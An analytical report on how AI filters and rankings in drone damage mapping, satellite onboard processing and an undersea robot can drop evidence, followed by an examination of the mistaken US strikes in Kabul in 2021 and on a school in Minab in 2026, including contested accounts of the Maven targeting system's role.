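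That study also cites a case of people misjudging damage in drone pictures, without any AI, after Hurricane Laura in 2020. Because of their mistakes, houses that could have been repaired were demolished. Practitioners can tolerate a false alarm about a road because a crew soon drives out to look, but a false alarm about a house can do permanent harm if nobody visits it first.

Reviewers are even less likely to notice that a place is missing. In the workflow that Manzini and colleagues describe, the person who checks the labels knows nothing about the flight and usually has no direct contact with the pilots or the emergency managers, so they can't judge whether the drone should have flown somewhere else.

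### Exercises and deployments since 2024

In September 2025 Manzini told Magill that the system was "in early beta" and that his team would want to be involved in any deployment. In their 2026 paper, Manzini and colleagues still listed only two operational deployments, after Debby and Helene.

Florida State University ran an exercise on 19 May 2026 that trained 23 drone teams in Florida and Missouri. The researchers processed nine of the resulting maps, taking an average of three and a half minutes per map. A newer building model labeled 83.4% of the buildings correctly, and the researchers now consider building assessment mature.

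That percentage is a poor measure of how well the model finds damage. Only 31 of the 320 buildings were damaged, so software that labelled every building undamaged would have been right about 90% of the time, or less if some outlines contained no building. The researchers acknowledge that the exercise was a weak test of the model because no disaster had taken place.

The road model failed badly, marking 35.3% of the road length as damaged when the researchers expected about 5%. Even if it had found all the damage, only about one in seven of the kilometres it marked would have been damaged. Shadows, dark asphalt and misplaced road lines caused many of the errors. The researchers concluded that the model was not ready for operational use, although they had earlier reported that it was useful after the two hurricanes. They had based that earlier judgement on conversations with practitioners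 in Florida, whereas the exercise included city streets and compared the output with the actual state of the roads. However, they compared only the totals, so it is still unknown how many damaged stretches the model missed.

Other groups have begun to produce similar maps. Manzini and colleagues mention a Spanish system that processed four drone maps after the 2024 floods in Valencia. McNabb (2026) reported in *FlyGuys and TerraFort Cut Disaster Damage Assessments from Months to Days* that the two companies had announced they cut damage assessment after Super Typhoon Sinlaku from months to ten days.

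Florida planned to use the building model in the 2026 hurricane season. The biggest remaining delay is uploading the maps to the researchers, which took about an hour during the exercise even though the networks were intact. Drone teams could avoid the upload by running the software on their own laptops, but Manzini and colleagues insist that someone skilled in machine learning must check the results. A team without such a person will have to either send the map away for a check or give managers labels that no expert has seen.

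## Satellites and robots that discard data before sending it

Satellites in orbit and robots on the seabed depend on slow links, so onboard software often determines which data they send first and which they never send. Nobody can fetch a memory card from these machines, whereas after Hurricane Helene someone could still carry a damage map to the emergency managers by hand.

### How little a small satellite can send

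A satellite in low orbit can transmit only while it passes over a ground station, which happens a few times a day. *STTORM-CD low-demand and high-impact disaster monitoring onboard satellites using change detection* (Herec, Sedmidubsky and Pitoňák, 2026) gives a typical transmission rate for small satellites of 0.5 to 12 megabytes per second. Images of a disaster can therefore arrive hours or days late.

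The images are large because many satellite cameras record far more than red, green and blue. In the ten colour bands that Herec and colleagues use, an image of one square kilometre takes up 195 kilobytes. At one megabyte per second, a satellite could send images of about 3,070 square kilometres in a ten-minute pass. If the camera photographs a strip 300 km wide, those images cover about 10 km of the strip's length, which the satellite flies over in less than two seconds. A faster link needs a bigger antenna and more power than many small missions can provide.

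### Phi-Sat-1 and the cloudy frames

Clouds are an obvious thing to leave out. The European Space Agency (ESA) launched Phi-Sat-1 in September 2020 to show that AI on a satellite could select the usable images. Giuffrida, Diana and colleagues (2020), in *CloudScout*, describe its filter, which works in four steps:

1. Software corrects the camera's image and keeps three of its colour bands.
2. A small neural network receives a frame of 512 by 512 pixels, about 30 km on each side.
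3. The network estimates the probability that the frame is "cloudy", which means that clouds cover at least 70% of it.
4. The satellite discards a frame labelled cloudy. As *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection* (2023) puts it formally, the label is 0 or 1, and a frame with a 1 never reaches the ground.

A miss here is a usable frame that the filter discards. The mission's requirements allowed misses in at most 1.2% of frames, so Giuffrida and colleagues doubled the training penalty for calling a usable frame cloudy. The network then wrongly discarded 1.0% of frames and wrongly kept 6.8%. It kept about 98% of usable frames and cut the number of frames to send by a third. These figures somewhat overstate its performance because they include results on the frames used for training. The researchers had also simulated the frames from another satellite's images,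 since the new camera had not yet taken any.

The average also doesn't show which kinds of frames are lost. On 24 difficult frames, many showing snow, ice or salt lakes, the network discarded two of the 16 usable ones, both of which showed ice. Clouds covered 35% of a frame of the Aral Sea, but the network gave it a 99% probability of being cloudy. If this pattern held in orbit, a researcher studying lake ice would lose winter frames far more often than the overall figure suggests, and the frames that arrived would underrepresent ice.

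*Revisiting-Aware In-Orbit Edge Computing for Earth Observation* (2026) proposes a check for bright ground that the software mistakes for cloud. If the software has called every recent image of a place cloudy, it compares the new image with an earlier one. Clouds change between visits and ice mostly stays, so a close match suggests bright ground. The check would not work on a satellite that had deleted all its earlier images of the place.

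Giuffrida and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no filter causes a "complete loss of data" when it detects clouds. Software on the ground can sometimes reconstruct the land under a cloud from other dates or colour bands, but only if it has the image. Giuffrida and colleagues suggested labelling each pixel instead, so that the satellite could blank out the clouds and send the rest. *The Φ-Sat-1 mission* (Giuffrida, Fanucci and Meoni, 2021) describes a network that labels pixels this way, but the network was still meant to discard cloudy images on board.

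### STTORM-CD and the ranking of floods

Floods are harder to recognise than clouds, because a flooded field can look like a lake. The software has to know what the place looked like before. But uncompressed "before" images of Europe without Russia would fill 1,152 gigabytes, and small satellites typically have tens to hundreds. STTORM-CD, the system that Herec and colleagues designed, stores summaries instead:

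1. The software cuts each image into tiles of 32 by 32 pixels, which cover 320 metres on each side.
2. A neural network turns each tile into a list of 128 numbers. The list takes up 512 bytes, compared with 20,480 for the tile, so Europe fits into 29 gigabytes.
3. When the satellite photographs the same place again, the network turns the new tile into a list as well.
4. The software calculates the cosine distance between the new list *a* and an old list *b*, which is 1 − *a*·*b*/(|*a*||*b*|). The distance is zero if the two lists have the same proportions. With several old lists, it uses the smallest distance or the average.
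5. The satellite sends the tiles with the largest distances first.

This works only if floods produce larger distances than the seasons do. The network comes from an earlier system by Růžička, Vaughan and colleagues (2022), in *RaVÆn*, which learned without labelled examples. According to Herec and colleagues, it could ignore a flood and pick out blooming fields. They therefore retrained it on sets of three tiles from one place: an old one, a more recent one from before the flood, and one from after it. Training reduces the quantity

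max{*d*(old, recent) − *d*(old, flooded) + *m*, 0},

where *d* is the distance and *m* is the share of the tile that changed. This reaches zero when the flooded tile is further from the old tile than the recent one is, by at least *m*. The network thus learns to give seasonal changes small distances and floods large ones.

Herec and colleagues tested the ranking on floods in Laos, Brazil, Niger and Germany. For each amount of data a satellite might send, they compared the changed area delivered with the area a perfect ranking would have delivered. Averaged over all amounts, the best version of STTORM-CD delivered 87% of that area, and the best version of the earlier system delivered 54%. But when the satellite could send only about the top 2 to 10% of tiles, a simple formula that compares green and near-infrared light to find water did slightly better.

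All these tests took place on the ground. In orbit, the satellite would also have to work out exactly which piece of land each tile shows before it could find the right summary, and Herec and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem.

### Ten places in the queue

Suppose the satellite has photographed 100 tiles after a storm and can send only ten on its next pass. The distances in this example are invented.

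| What the tile shows | Number of tiles | Distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded land | 8 | 0.60–0.90 | 1–8 |
| Newly ploughed fields | 6 | 0.35–0.50 | 9–14 |
| Houses wrecked by wind | 4 | 0.20–0.30 | 15–18 |
| Little or no change | 82 | 0–0.15 | 19–100 |

The satellite sends the eight flooded tiles and two ploughed fields. An emergency manager who checks them finds a precision of 80% and has no reason to complain, but the satellite has not sent the four tiles that show wrecked houses. It would need room for 18 tiles to include all four.

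A ranked queue has no fixed threshold, so whether a tile gets through depends on what else the satellite has photographed. A large, familiar disaster can therefore crowd out a smaller, unfamiliar one. If the eight flooded tiles had stayed dry and looked unchanged, the ploughed fields would have taken the first six places and the wrecked houses the last four. The manager would then have received all four house tiles, even though their distances would have been the same.

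Retraining on floods made STTORM-CD's network worse at ranking hurricane damage. The smallest version fell from 80% of the achievable change to 70%, and the larger versions lost four to five points. To deliver every changed tile in the hurricane images, the best version would have had to send 95% of all tiles, although only 28% had changed. This is a harsh measure, because a single badly ranked tile can determine the result. The images' low resolution also contributes to the problem. Each pixel covers ten metres, so a wrecked house is barely visible, and Herec and colleagues recommend leaving hurricanes to satellites with sharper cameras.

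### Time and bandwidth saved in fires and floods

Filtering on board can still be the best choice for people responding to a disaster. *Assessing the Added Value of Onboard Earth Observation Processing* (Thind, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) compares services that map burnt land from images processed on the ground. The European forest fire service takes days to provide its first information, and the European Union's emergency mapping service takes hours. Italy's planned service would process images on its IRIDE satellites, but its figure of minutes to hours is a target, not a measurement.

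In *A Generic On-Board AI Processing Chain for Earth Observation*, Foulon, Ramos Medina and colleagues (2026) tested fire-mapping software on a computer board intended for satellites. The software marks each pixel as fire or no fire, which takes one bit, while the 13 colour bands of the original image take 208 bits per pixel. An image of 1,024 by 6,144 pixels therefore shrinks from 164 megabytes to 0.8, before any compression. At one megabyte per second, transmission would take less than a second instead of almost three minutes.

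The software found 97% of the fire pixels, and 92% of the pixels it marked were fire. The calculation took 0.11 seconds on its own, but one to three minutes when the researchers ran it under the program that would schedule it on a satellite. That is about as much time as it saves in transmission, although the test setup was not optimised and a satellite could run the calculation while waiting for its next pass. Foulon and colleagues have not yet measured the saving over a whole mission.

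Their recall is measured in pixels rather than fires, so the software could miss a small new fire entirely with little effect on the figure. The reference maps also came from a method that relies on the infrared light of flames. If that method and the software both missed a fire, the test would not have counted it as a miss.

For floods, the best version of STTORM-CD delivered every changed tile after sending 68% of the data. With a perfect ranking, 22% would have been enough. On a high-end satellite computer, the smallest network took 3.4 milliseconds per tile, or about 23 seconds for the whole test set. The order in which tiles arrive may matter more to a flood coordinator than how much less data is sent. If the satellite sent its tiles in random order, the first tenth would contain only about a tenth of the flooding.

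### A robot that asks its operator what is interesting

A satellite follows its orbit, but a robot can also choose where to look. Jamieson, How and Girdhar (2020), in *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments*, designed software for places such as the deep sea, where a robot communicates by sound and can send only an occasional picture. The operator cannot specify in advance everything that would be interesting, because nobody knows what is there. The robot therefore repeats five steps:

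1. It moves a short distance and takes a picture.
2. It reduces the picture to a brief description of its contents, such as a mixture of sand and coral, and uses this to predict what nearby places look like.
3. If the operator has answered a question about an earlier picture, the robot updates its model of the operator's interests. The answer is only "interesting" or "not interesting".
4. It generates 50 possible paths, adds up the predicted interest along each one, and follows the best.
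5. If no question is waiting for an answer, it chooses a picture to send.

The robot asks the operator about the picture whose answer should improve its path the most. It calculates the best path for each possible answer and compares it with the current path. Suppose the robot estimates a 30% chance that the operator would find a sponge interesting. If the answer were yes, switching to a new path would add four interesting pictures, and if it were no, the path would stay the same. Asking about the sponge is then worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 pictures. The operator's interest in gravel might be more uncertain, at 50%, but if there is no more gravel within reach, asking about it is worth nothing because the answer cannot change the path.

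Jamieson and colleagues ran 69,120 simulations on artificial maps and a map of a real coral reef. With their method of choosing questions, the robot collected up to 17% more pictures of interest than with the next-best method. Robots that adapted their paths collected up to 30% more than robots on fixed routes over a very slow link, and up to 230% more over a fast one. The simulations assumed perfect sensing, so the gains at sea could be smaller.

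However, the robot learned the operator's interests less accurately than a version that chose its questions to learn as much as possible. It also can ask only about things it has photographed. If an unknown species lives off the robot's chosen path, the operator can't mark it as interesting.

### Searching where the last finds were

When the operator labels an image "not interesting", that at least corrects a false alarm by the robot. A system can err more if it searches where it has found things before and learns only from the images it has sent.

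Suppose a drone takes 150 pictures per round over two valleys, and 20% of the pictures of each valley show storm damage. The filter detects 80% of those damage pictures in the open valley and 40% in the wooded one. In round one, the drone divides its pictures equally between the valleys. The team then retrains the filter on the pictures the drone sent, and in round two the drone divides its pictures in proportion to the damage found in round one. Two-thirds of the damage examples used for retraining came from the open valley, so assume the filter now detects 90% of the damage pictures there and 30% in the wooded valley.

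| | Open valley | Wooded valley |
|---|---|---|
| Round one: pictures taken | 75 | 75 |
| Pictures with damage | 15 | 15 |
| Damage found | 12 | 6 |
| Round two: pictures taken | 100 | 50 |
| Pictures with damage | 20 | 10 |
| Damage found | 18 | 3 |

The valleys are equally damaged, but the ratio of finds has gone from 2:1 to 6:1. The total number of finds has also risen from 18 to 21, so the team would probably conclude that the system had improved. In round three, the wooded valley would get only about 21 of the 150 pictures.

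Choosing where to look causes part of this even without retraining. If recall had stayed the same, the finds in round two would have been 16 and 4. If the filter's recall stays *k* times as high in one valley as in the other, the ratio of finds in round *n* is *kⁿ*. Here *k* is 2, so the ratio would reach 8:1 in the third round. The team could slow this by reserving some pictures for the wooded valley whatever the filter found there, but it would make fewer finds in total.

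### When conditions drift away from the training data

A filter can also get worse when the data it receives changes, for example because of a new region, a different season or an ageing sensor. Engineers call this drift, and it can begin with the first image. *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* (2026) reports that the first images from Phi-Sat-1's successor differed significantly from the simulated ones used in development, so at that stage the developers checked only whether their software ran properly. On a replica of the satellite's systems, the software agreed with the reference version on 99.96% of pixels. This shows that they had installed it correctly, but not that it could find anything unusual in the sea.

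In *Orbit-AWARE*, Geng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that drift is especially harmful when the filter controls which images are sent. The filter may score important images too low, or score unimportant ones so high that they use up the transmission capacity. Either way, people on the ground lose important images, including those they would need to notice the problem and retrain the filter. Geng and colleagues call this a "self-blinding loop". For example, a filter that learned from summer fires might give low scores to images of burnt houses under snow. The ground team would then receive few such images to label, and the next version of the filter would again learn mostly from summer fires.

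They propose to interrupt the loop as follows:

1. The satellite always saves some images without regard to their scores.
2. Software monitors the images, the scores and the contents of the queue for unusual changes.
3. If it detects one, the satellite immediately saves more images that the filter would not have chosen.
4. People on the ground label the images they receive and retrain the filter.
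5. The new version first runs without controlling anything. It takes over in stages if it passes a test, and the old version remains available.

The third step comes before anyone knows whether the filter has got worse. A sudden rise in high scores could mean that the filter is failing or that there are more fires. If the satellite waited for people on the ground to find out which, it might already have deleted the images they needed to tell.

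Geng and colleagues tested the design on 577 image tiles from a wildfire in Southern California, using a filter trained on other disasters. Badly damaged or destroyed buildings appeared in 130 tiles, but the link could carry only 58 tiles. To create drift, the researchers used the correct labels to order the tiles so that the filter's scores for damaged tiles started high and fell, while its scores for the other tiles rose.

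| Method | Tiles with serious damage delivered |
|---|---|
| Ideal selection using the correct labels | 54 |
| Orbit-AWARE | 40 |
| Fixed response after an alarm and a delay | 35 |
| Unchanged filter | 32 |
| Fixed share of tiles chosen without regard to score | 28 |

A random selection would have delivered about 13 damaged tiles, so even the drifting filter was much better than no filter. Reserving a fixed share of the link for unscored tiles reduced the number of damaged tiles delivered by four. Orbit-AWARE reacted in the third of 18 time periods, while the method with a delay reacted in the seventeenth. Orbit-AWARE's lead of five tiles is weak evidence because it comes from one sequence that the researchers had arranged, and damage from a real fire would not appear in that order.

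The retraining results better support the argument. Geng and colleagues used a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. In a separate audit, the old filter scored 0.631 and two retrained versions scored 0.651 and 0.696. But on the tiles that had reached the ground, the retrained versions appeared worse than the old filter, by 0.107 and 0.033 respectively. The procedure rejected the first version, and accepted the second only because it tolerated a drop of up to 0.05. A team that kept whichever version did best on those tiles would have kept the old filter, which scored lowest in the audit. The old filter had helped choose the tiles, and 69% of them showed serious damage, compared with 23% of the full set. With at most 58 tiles, chance could also explain some of the difference.

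### What remains after the filter has run

Suppose a satellite passed over a village during a fire and sent nothing. What an investigator can find out afterwards depends on what the satellite kept:

| What the satellite kept | What an investigator can recover |
|---|---|
| Nothing | At best, an image of the same place from another satellite or another day |
| A log of times, places and scores | Which images the filter rejected and how close they came to being sent, but not what they showed |
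| A summary like STTORM-CD's | How much the place had changed by the network's own measure |
| A map of the pixels marked as fire | What the software found, but not what it missed |
| The full image | Everything the camera recorded, including the filter's misses |

With the full image, the investigator can also run a different filter or try a lower threshold to see whether either would have caught the fire. If the satellite has deleted the image, nobody can repeat the decision on the same evidence, and the fire may be out by the next pass.

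Storing images on board only delays their deletion. A small satellite with 100 gigabytes of storage can hold uncompressed ten-band images of about 512,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain, before it must overwrite any. Until then, people on the ground can request a specific area, and at one megabyte per second the satellite could send one square kilometre in a fifth of a second. But someone must suspect that the filter missed something there and ask before the images are overwritten, unless the satellite also keeps and sends a random sample of what it discards.

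Jamieson and colleagues' robot keeps its pictures, so the operator can look through all of them after the mission. The operator could find a species that the robot had photographed without querying the operator about it, but would have no record of the places the robot skipped.

ESA originally planned for Phi-Sat-2, which it launched in August 2024, to send down only the results of its AI processing. According to ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* (2025), the team decided during the first months of testing to give users the underlying images as well, because developers could use them to build and train their software. The satellite still discards cloudy images. A researcher can therefore search the published images for ships that the ship detector missed, but cannot check whether the cloud filter discarded clear images.

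## Two mistaken US strikes: Kabul in 2021 and Minab in 2026

Armed forces have far more storage than a small satellite and can usually keep what their sensors collect, but the people who approve an attack may still not learn what the data contain. In August 2021, American forces misread drone video of a car in Kabul and killed ten civilians. In February 2026, according to a preliminary military inquiry, an American missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. About seven years earlier, an American analyst had noticed that the building seemed to be a school.

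### Kabul, 29 August 2021

As American troops were leaving Afghanistan, US forces received information that terrorists would use a white Toyota Corolla in an attack near Kabul airport. They watched a white Corolla driven by Zemari Ahmadi, then destroyed it in a drone strike that killed him and nine other people, seven of them children. The military called it a "righteous strike". According to *Through the Drone Looking Glass*, by the legal scholar Shiri Krebs in Articles of War, the New York Times investigated, and an Air Force inquiry then found that the car had posed no danger and that all the dead were civilians. The inquiry found no violation of the law and blamed "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support an existing belief.

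*Above the law* (Krebs, 2023) reports that the intelligence included eight hours of drone video. The evidence was on the screen, but people interpreted it according to what they expected to see, taking each of Ahmadi's movements as a further sign that he was the bomber.

Long observation can make this error worse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a car carries a bomb, and the driver makes three stops that an innocent driver would be just as likely to make. The chance should stay at 10%. But an analyst who expects a bomb might judge each stop to be twice as likely for a bomber as for an innocent driver. The analyst's odds start at 1 to 9 and double with each stop, reaching 8 to 9, or a 47% chance. A commander who hears only about "three suspicious stops" can't correct the mistake.

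Sensors sometimes fail to record the decisive detail. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people. Krebs notes that the crew relied partly on infrared images, which could not show the colour of the hospital's red cross.

Krebs recommends making analysts' disagreements more visible and having other agencies offer alternative interpretations. She does not argue that commanders would do better without aerial images. A reviewer from another agency would have needed only the existing video and some time in Kabul, but in Minab would also have needed to find information missing from the target file.

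### The strike on the school

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of 28 February 2026, a school day. When staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they called parents to collect their children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Many parents had not yet arrived when at least two missiles hit the school.

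Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, lists at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Elsewhere it gives a minimum of 152, because it could not confirm every name independently. Its upper estimate is 168. In April, Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156, including a six-month-old fetus. Other figures from Iranian officials and state media range from 168 to 182. The lower totals are probably more reliable because they come from later counts of identified victims.

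In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers had created the coordinates from outdated data that labelled the school a military target. Airwars notes that by June the United States had still said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base.

### How the building changed

The school building was once part of a base used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times found from satellite images that the school was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, and three public entrances opened. Later images showed a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the dividing wall to 2015 and reports that a play area was visible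 on Google Earth by 2017.

People could also find the school without a satellite. It had a website, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

However, Associated Press found that the building and the base still lay inside the same walled compound, and some of the pupils were children of Guard officers who worked there. Albergotti argues that a reviewer who did not compare recent images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the military label.

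### The analyst's note and the target database

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of possible targets. According to the Washington Post, each has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. A person familiar with the process thought that either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters that oversaw the war, was probably responsible for the school's entry. If even insiders are unsure who maintains an entry, an analyst who finds an error may not know whom to tell.

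The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. These details come from a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

According to press reports cited in a letter from senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the naval facility seemed to have become a school, but entered the note in a tool that was not connected to the target database. The letter adds that staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without updating the database. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

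Old imagery, which press accounts often blame, cannot fully explain the mistake. According to The Decoder, the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the wall, the separate entrances and the play area had been there for at least two years. If the images were sharp enough, they should have shown that the building was no longer an ordinary part of the base. Either nobody examined them closely, or those who did were not looking for a school.

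Reviewers who opened an entry labelled as a naval facility may have seen what they expected to see, as the analysts in Kabul did. They may also have checked only that the building was still standing. The New York Times reports that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the DIA, which focused more on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China. An office with many urgent entries to update has little reason to look closely at a familiar building that appears unchanged.

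### Warnings and checks before the strike

A former defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that once a site is in the database, it might not get another review until commanders consider striking it. The final checks are therefore especially important for old entries.

Three sources told CNN that senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of them said that commanders went ahead out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war (CNN, summarised in Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The alerts were built into the platform used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike,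 report reveals* (2026).

Commanders could see from these warnings that the information was old, but apparently not that this building was a school. That matters if many entries carried the same warning. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets have an age warning, and six of those are now civilian buildings. A commander who rechecks all 600 will find nothing wrong with 594. People who see such warnings every day may learn to click past them, even though finding the six errors justifies rechecking all 600.

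American targeting doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check of whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process. Three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting.

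Other people, including legal advisers and usually a three-star commander, also had to approve the targets. But several approvals offer little protection against an error in a file that everyone relies on. Suppose each of three reviewers has an 80% chance of noticing a mistaken target. If their checks are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If all three rely on a file that describes the school as a naval building, they may all miss the mistake every time. A lawyer can apply the law correctly to that description and still approve a strike on the school.

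A separate "no-strike list" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites should have been another check. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. He said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the office stopped its work on updating the list. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Hegseth cut the military's civilian-harm teams by 90%.

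### Where the evidence dropped out

The reported failures mostly belong to the last two of the four stages of loss:

| Reported failure | Stage of loss |
|---|---|
| The 2019 note stayed in a separate tool | Kept but not shown |
| The target file relied on imagery about seven years old | Kept but not shown, since newer images existed |
| Later reviewers did not correct the entry | Shown but not used, if their images showed the changes. Otherwise kept but not shown |
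| The no-strike list was out of date | Kept but not shown, if officials had a record of the school elsewhere |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Shown but not used |
| Nobody may have started the optional vetting | Kept but not shown, because nobody looked for the stored evidence |

The first two stages do not explain the failure. Satellites had photographed the changes, and at least some of the images still existed when reporters looked for them after the strike. The analyst's note also survived. If the military had deleted it, the public might know that the target data were old but not that somebody had recorded a doubt in 2019.

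A commander who ignored a warning about old intelligence knew there was something to check, but the people who never saw the note about the school had nothing to prompt them. That makes the loss of the note more like a search detector's miss, although the cause was a missing link between databases, not an AI filter.

### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to find possible militant hideouts in drone video. Palantir's Maven Smart System now does much more, as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes. It works in roughly this order:

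1. It collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data.
2. It combines them into one picture of the battlefield.
3. It helps users identify targets and rank them by importance.
4. It suggests which unit should attack, with what weapon and from which direction.
5. After an attack, it can review damage reports and produce a new target list.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that a commander can select a target and arrange an attack on it by clicking on the screen.

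Since late 2024 Maven has also used Claude, Anthropic's language model. Published accounts differ on what Claude did in Iran. The New York Times says that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti says that it scans and summarises documents. Air Force Times says that it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. Each account could be true of a different part of the system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

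The Washington Post reports that during planning for Iran, Maven suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Pentagon officials stress that it does not independently select or remove them. That matters for deciding who is responsible, but the software can still affect a commander's choices. If a staff has time to carefully examine only 200 of the 2,000 sites the software ranks, the ranking can largely determine which 200 they examine.

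### What officials blamed in March and September

Early accounts mostly blamed people and old data. Officials told The New York Times on 11 March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they described as a common human mistake in wartime. A week later, Albergotti reported that humans were to blame. The compound was probably on a target list the military had built over decades, and the AI tools mainly helped identify unknown or moving targets. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list.

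By May the accounts were less clear. Klare wrote that AI's role was uncertain, but also that a preliminary Central Command assessment had found that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg report in which officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

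Palantir denies that its software was at fault. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) that the company declined to comment to the Washington Post in March but later said there was no evidence against its software.

The data were wrong according to both the March and September accounts, but the accounts differ on whether people would have caught the error if they had relied less on Maven. The two explanations are compatible, since an old database entry could have caused the error and overreliance on software could have kept people from catching it before the strike. But if Bloomberg is right that Maven recommended the site, Albergotti's description of the AI as mainly a tool for other kinds of target is incomplete.

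"Heavy reliance" could also mean more than one thing. Officers may have trusted Maven's recommendation because they assumed it had checked recent images, which would be automation bias. Or they may have used Maven to prepare more strikes than their staff could check, without believing it had verified any of them. It is unclear from the published summaries which the officials meant.

Almost all the sources are anonymous, and many had reasons to favour one explanation. People who support the AI programme might emphasise the old database, while commanders who bypassed warnings might prefer to blame the software. Palantir has a large contract to protect. The later account draws on officials who knew the findings of a longer inquiry, so it probably deserves more weight than the first explanations. But outsiders cannot compare the accounts with Maven's records until the military publishes its evidence.

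### Did the software hide the evidence?

The note was missing because the tool that held it had no link to the target database. The dates make it less likely that AI selection caused the original loss, since an analyst wrote the note in 2019 and Palantir's system did not include Claude until late 2024. No published account suggests that an algorithm read the note and gave it a low score.

According to CNN's sources, the target-development platform warned users that the intelligence was old. If they are right, it is also hard to claim that software concealed the problem entirely.

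Maven could still have hidden evidence later if it had access to the analyst's tool, the school's website or newer images but did not connect them with the target. That would resemble a detector failing to draw a box around a hiker in its picture. If Maven had access only to the database entry, it repeated an existing error. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need to know which data Maven could access before the strike and what it displayed to each user.

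A ranking can also make an old error more convincing. Suppose a database lists a school as a naval command building, and software gives it a high priority because command buildings matter. An officer then sees the mistaken entry with a rank, exact coordinates and a suggested weapon. These details add no evidence that the building is military, but they may make the entry look better checked. If this happened in Minab, the officer's mistake would be a commission error, because the software pointed to the wrong target. Failing to look for the missing note would be an omission error.

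Combining several systems into one display could have made this worse if officers no longer saw the age and origin of each piece of information, or it could have helped by placing an age warning where everyone would see it. Given the reported warnings, it is at least as plausible that combining them helped as that it did harm.

### Did speed leave too little time?

There is better evidence that the military moved too fast to notice what information was already missing. CNN's sources said commanders bypassed warnings to avoid delay, and officials who spoke to Bloomberg mentioned compressed timelines. A person familiar with the targeting process told the Washington Post that the number of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts at Central Command. Planners had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack.

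American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. By 8 April the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Faster planning can cause more mistakes even if each check remains as accurate as before, because it can produce more strikes than reviewers can handle.

In a hypothetical example, a staff can vet 500 old targets before a war begins. One in 100 entries is wrong, and vetting catches 90% of the errors.

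| | Slow planning | Fast planning |
|---|---|---|
| Targets attacked | 400 | 1,000 |
| Targets vetted | 400 | 500 |
| Wrong targets among those vetted | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong targets that vetting misses | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Wrong targets that nobody vets | 0 | 5 |
| Expected mistaken strikes | 0.4 | 5.5 |

The fast staff attacks two and a half times as many targets but makes almost 14 times as many mistakes. The extra mistakes come from attacking targets nobody has had time to vet, not from the software hiding anything.

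However, the school building had stood there for years, unlike a target that appears suddenly and might escape, and the United States chose when to begin the war. If vetting one old target takes four hours, which is a guess, 100 analysts could vet 1,000 targets in one 40-hour week. Those analysts would have had other work, but the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite images, have "dozens, even hundreds" of analysts at military commands, according to The New York Times. A delay of a few weeks might have allowed a much more thorough check.

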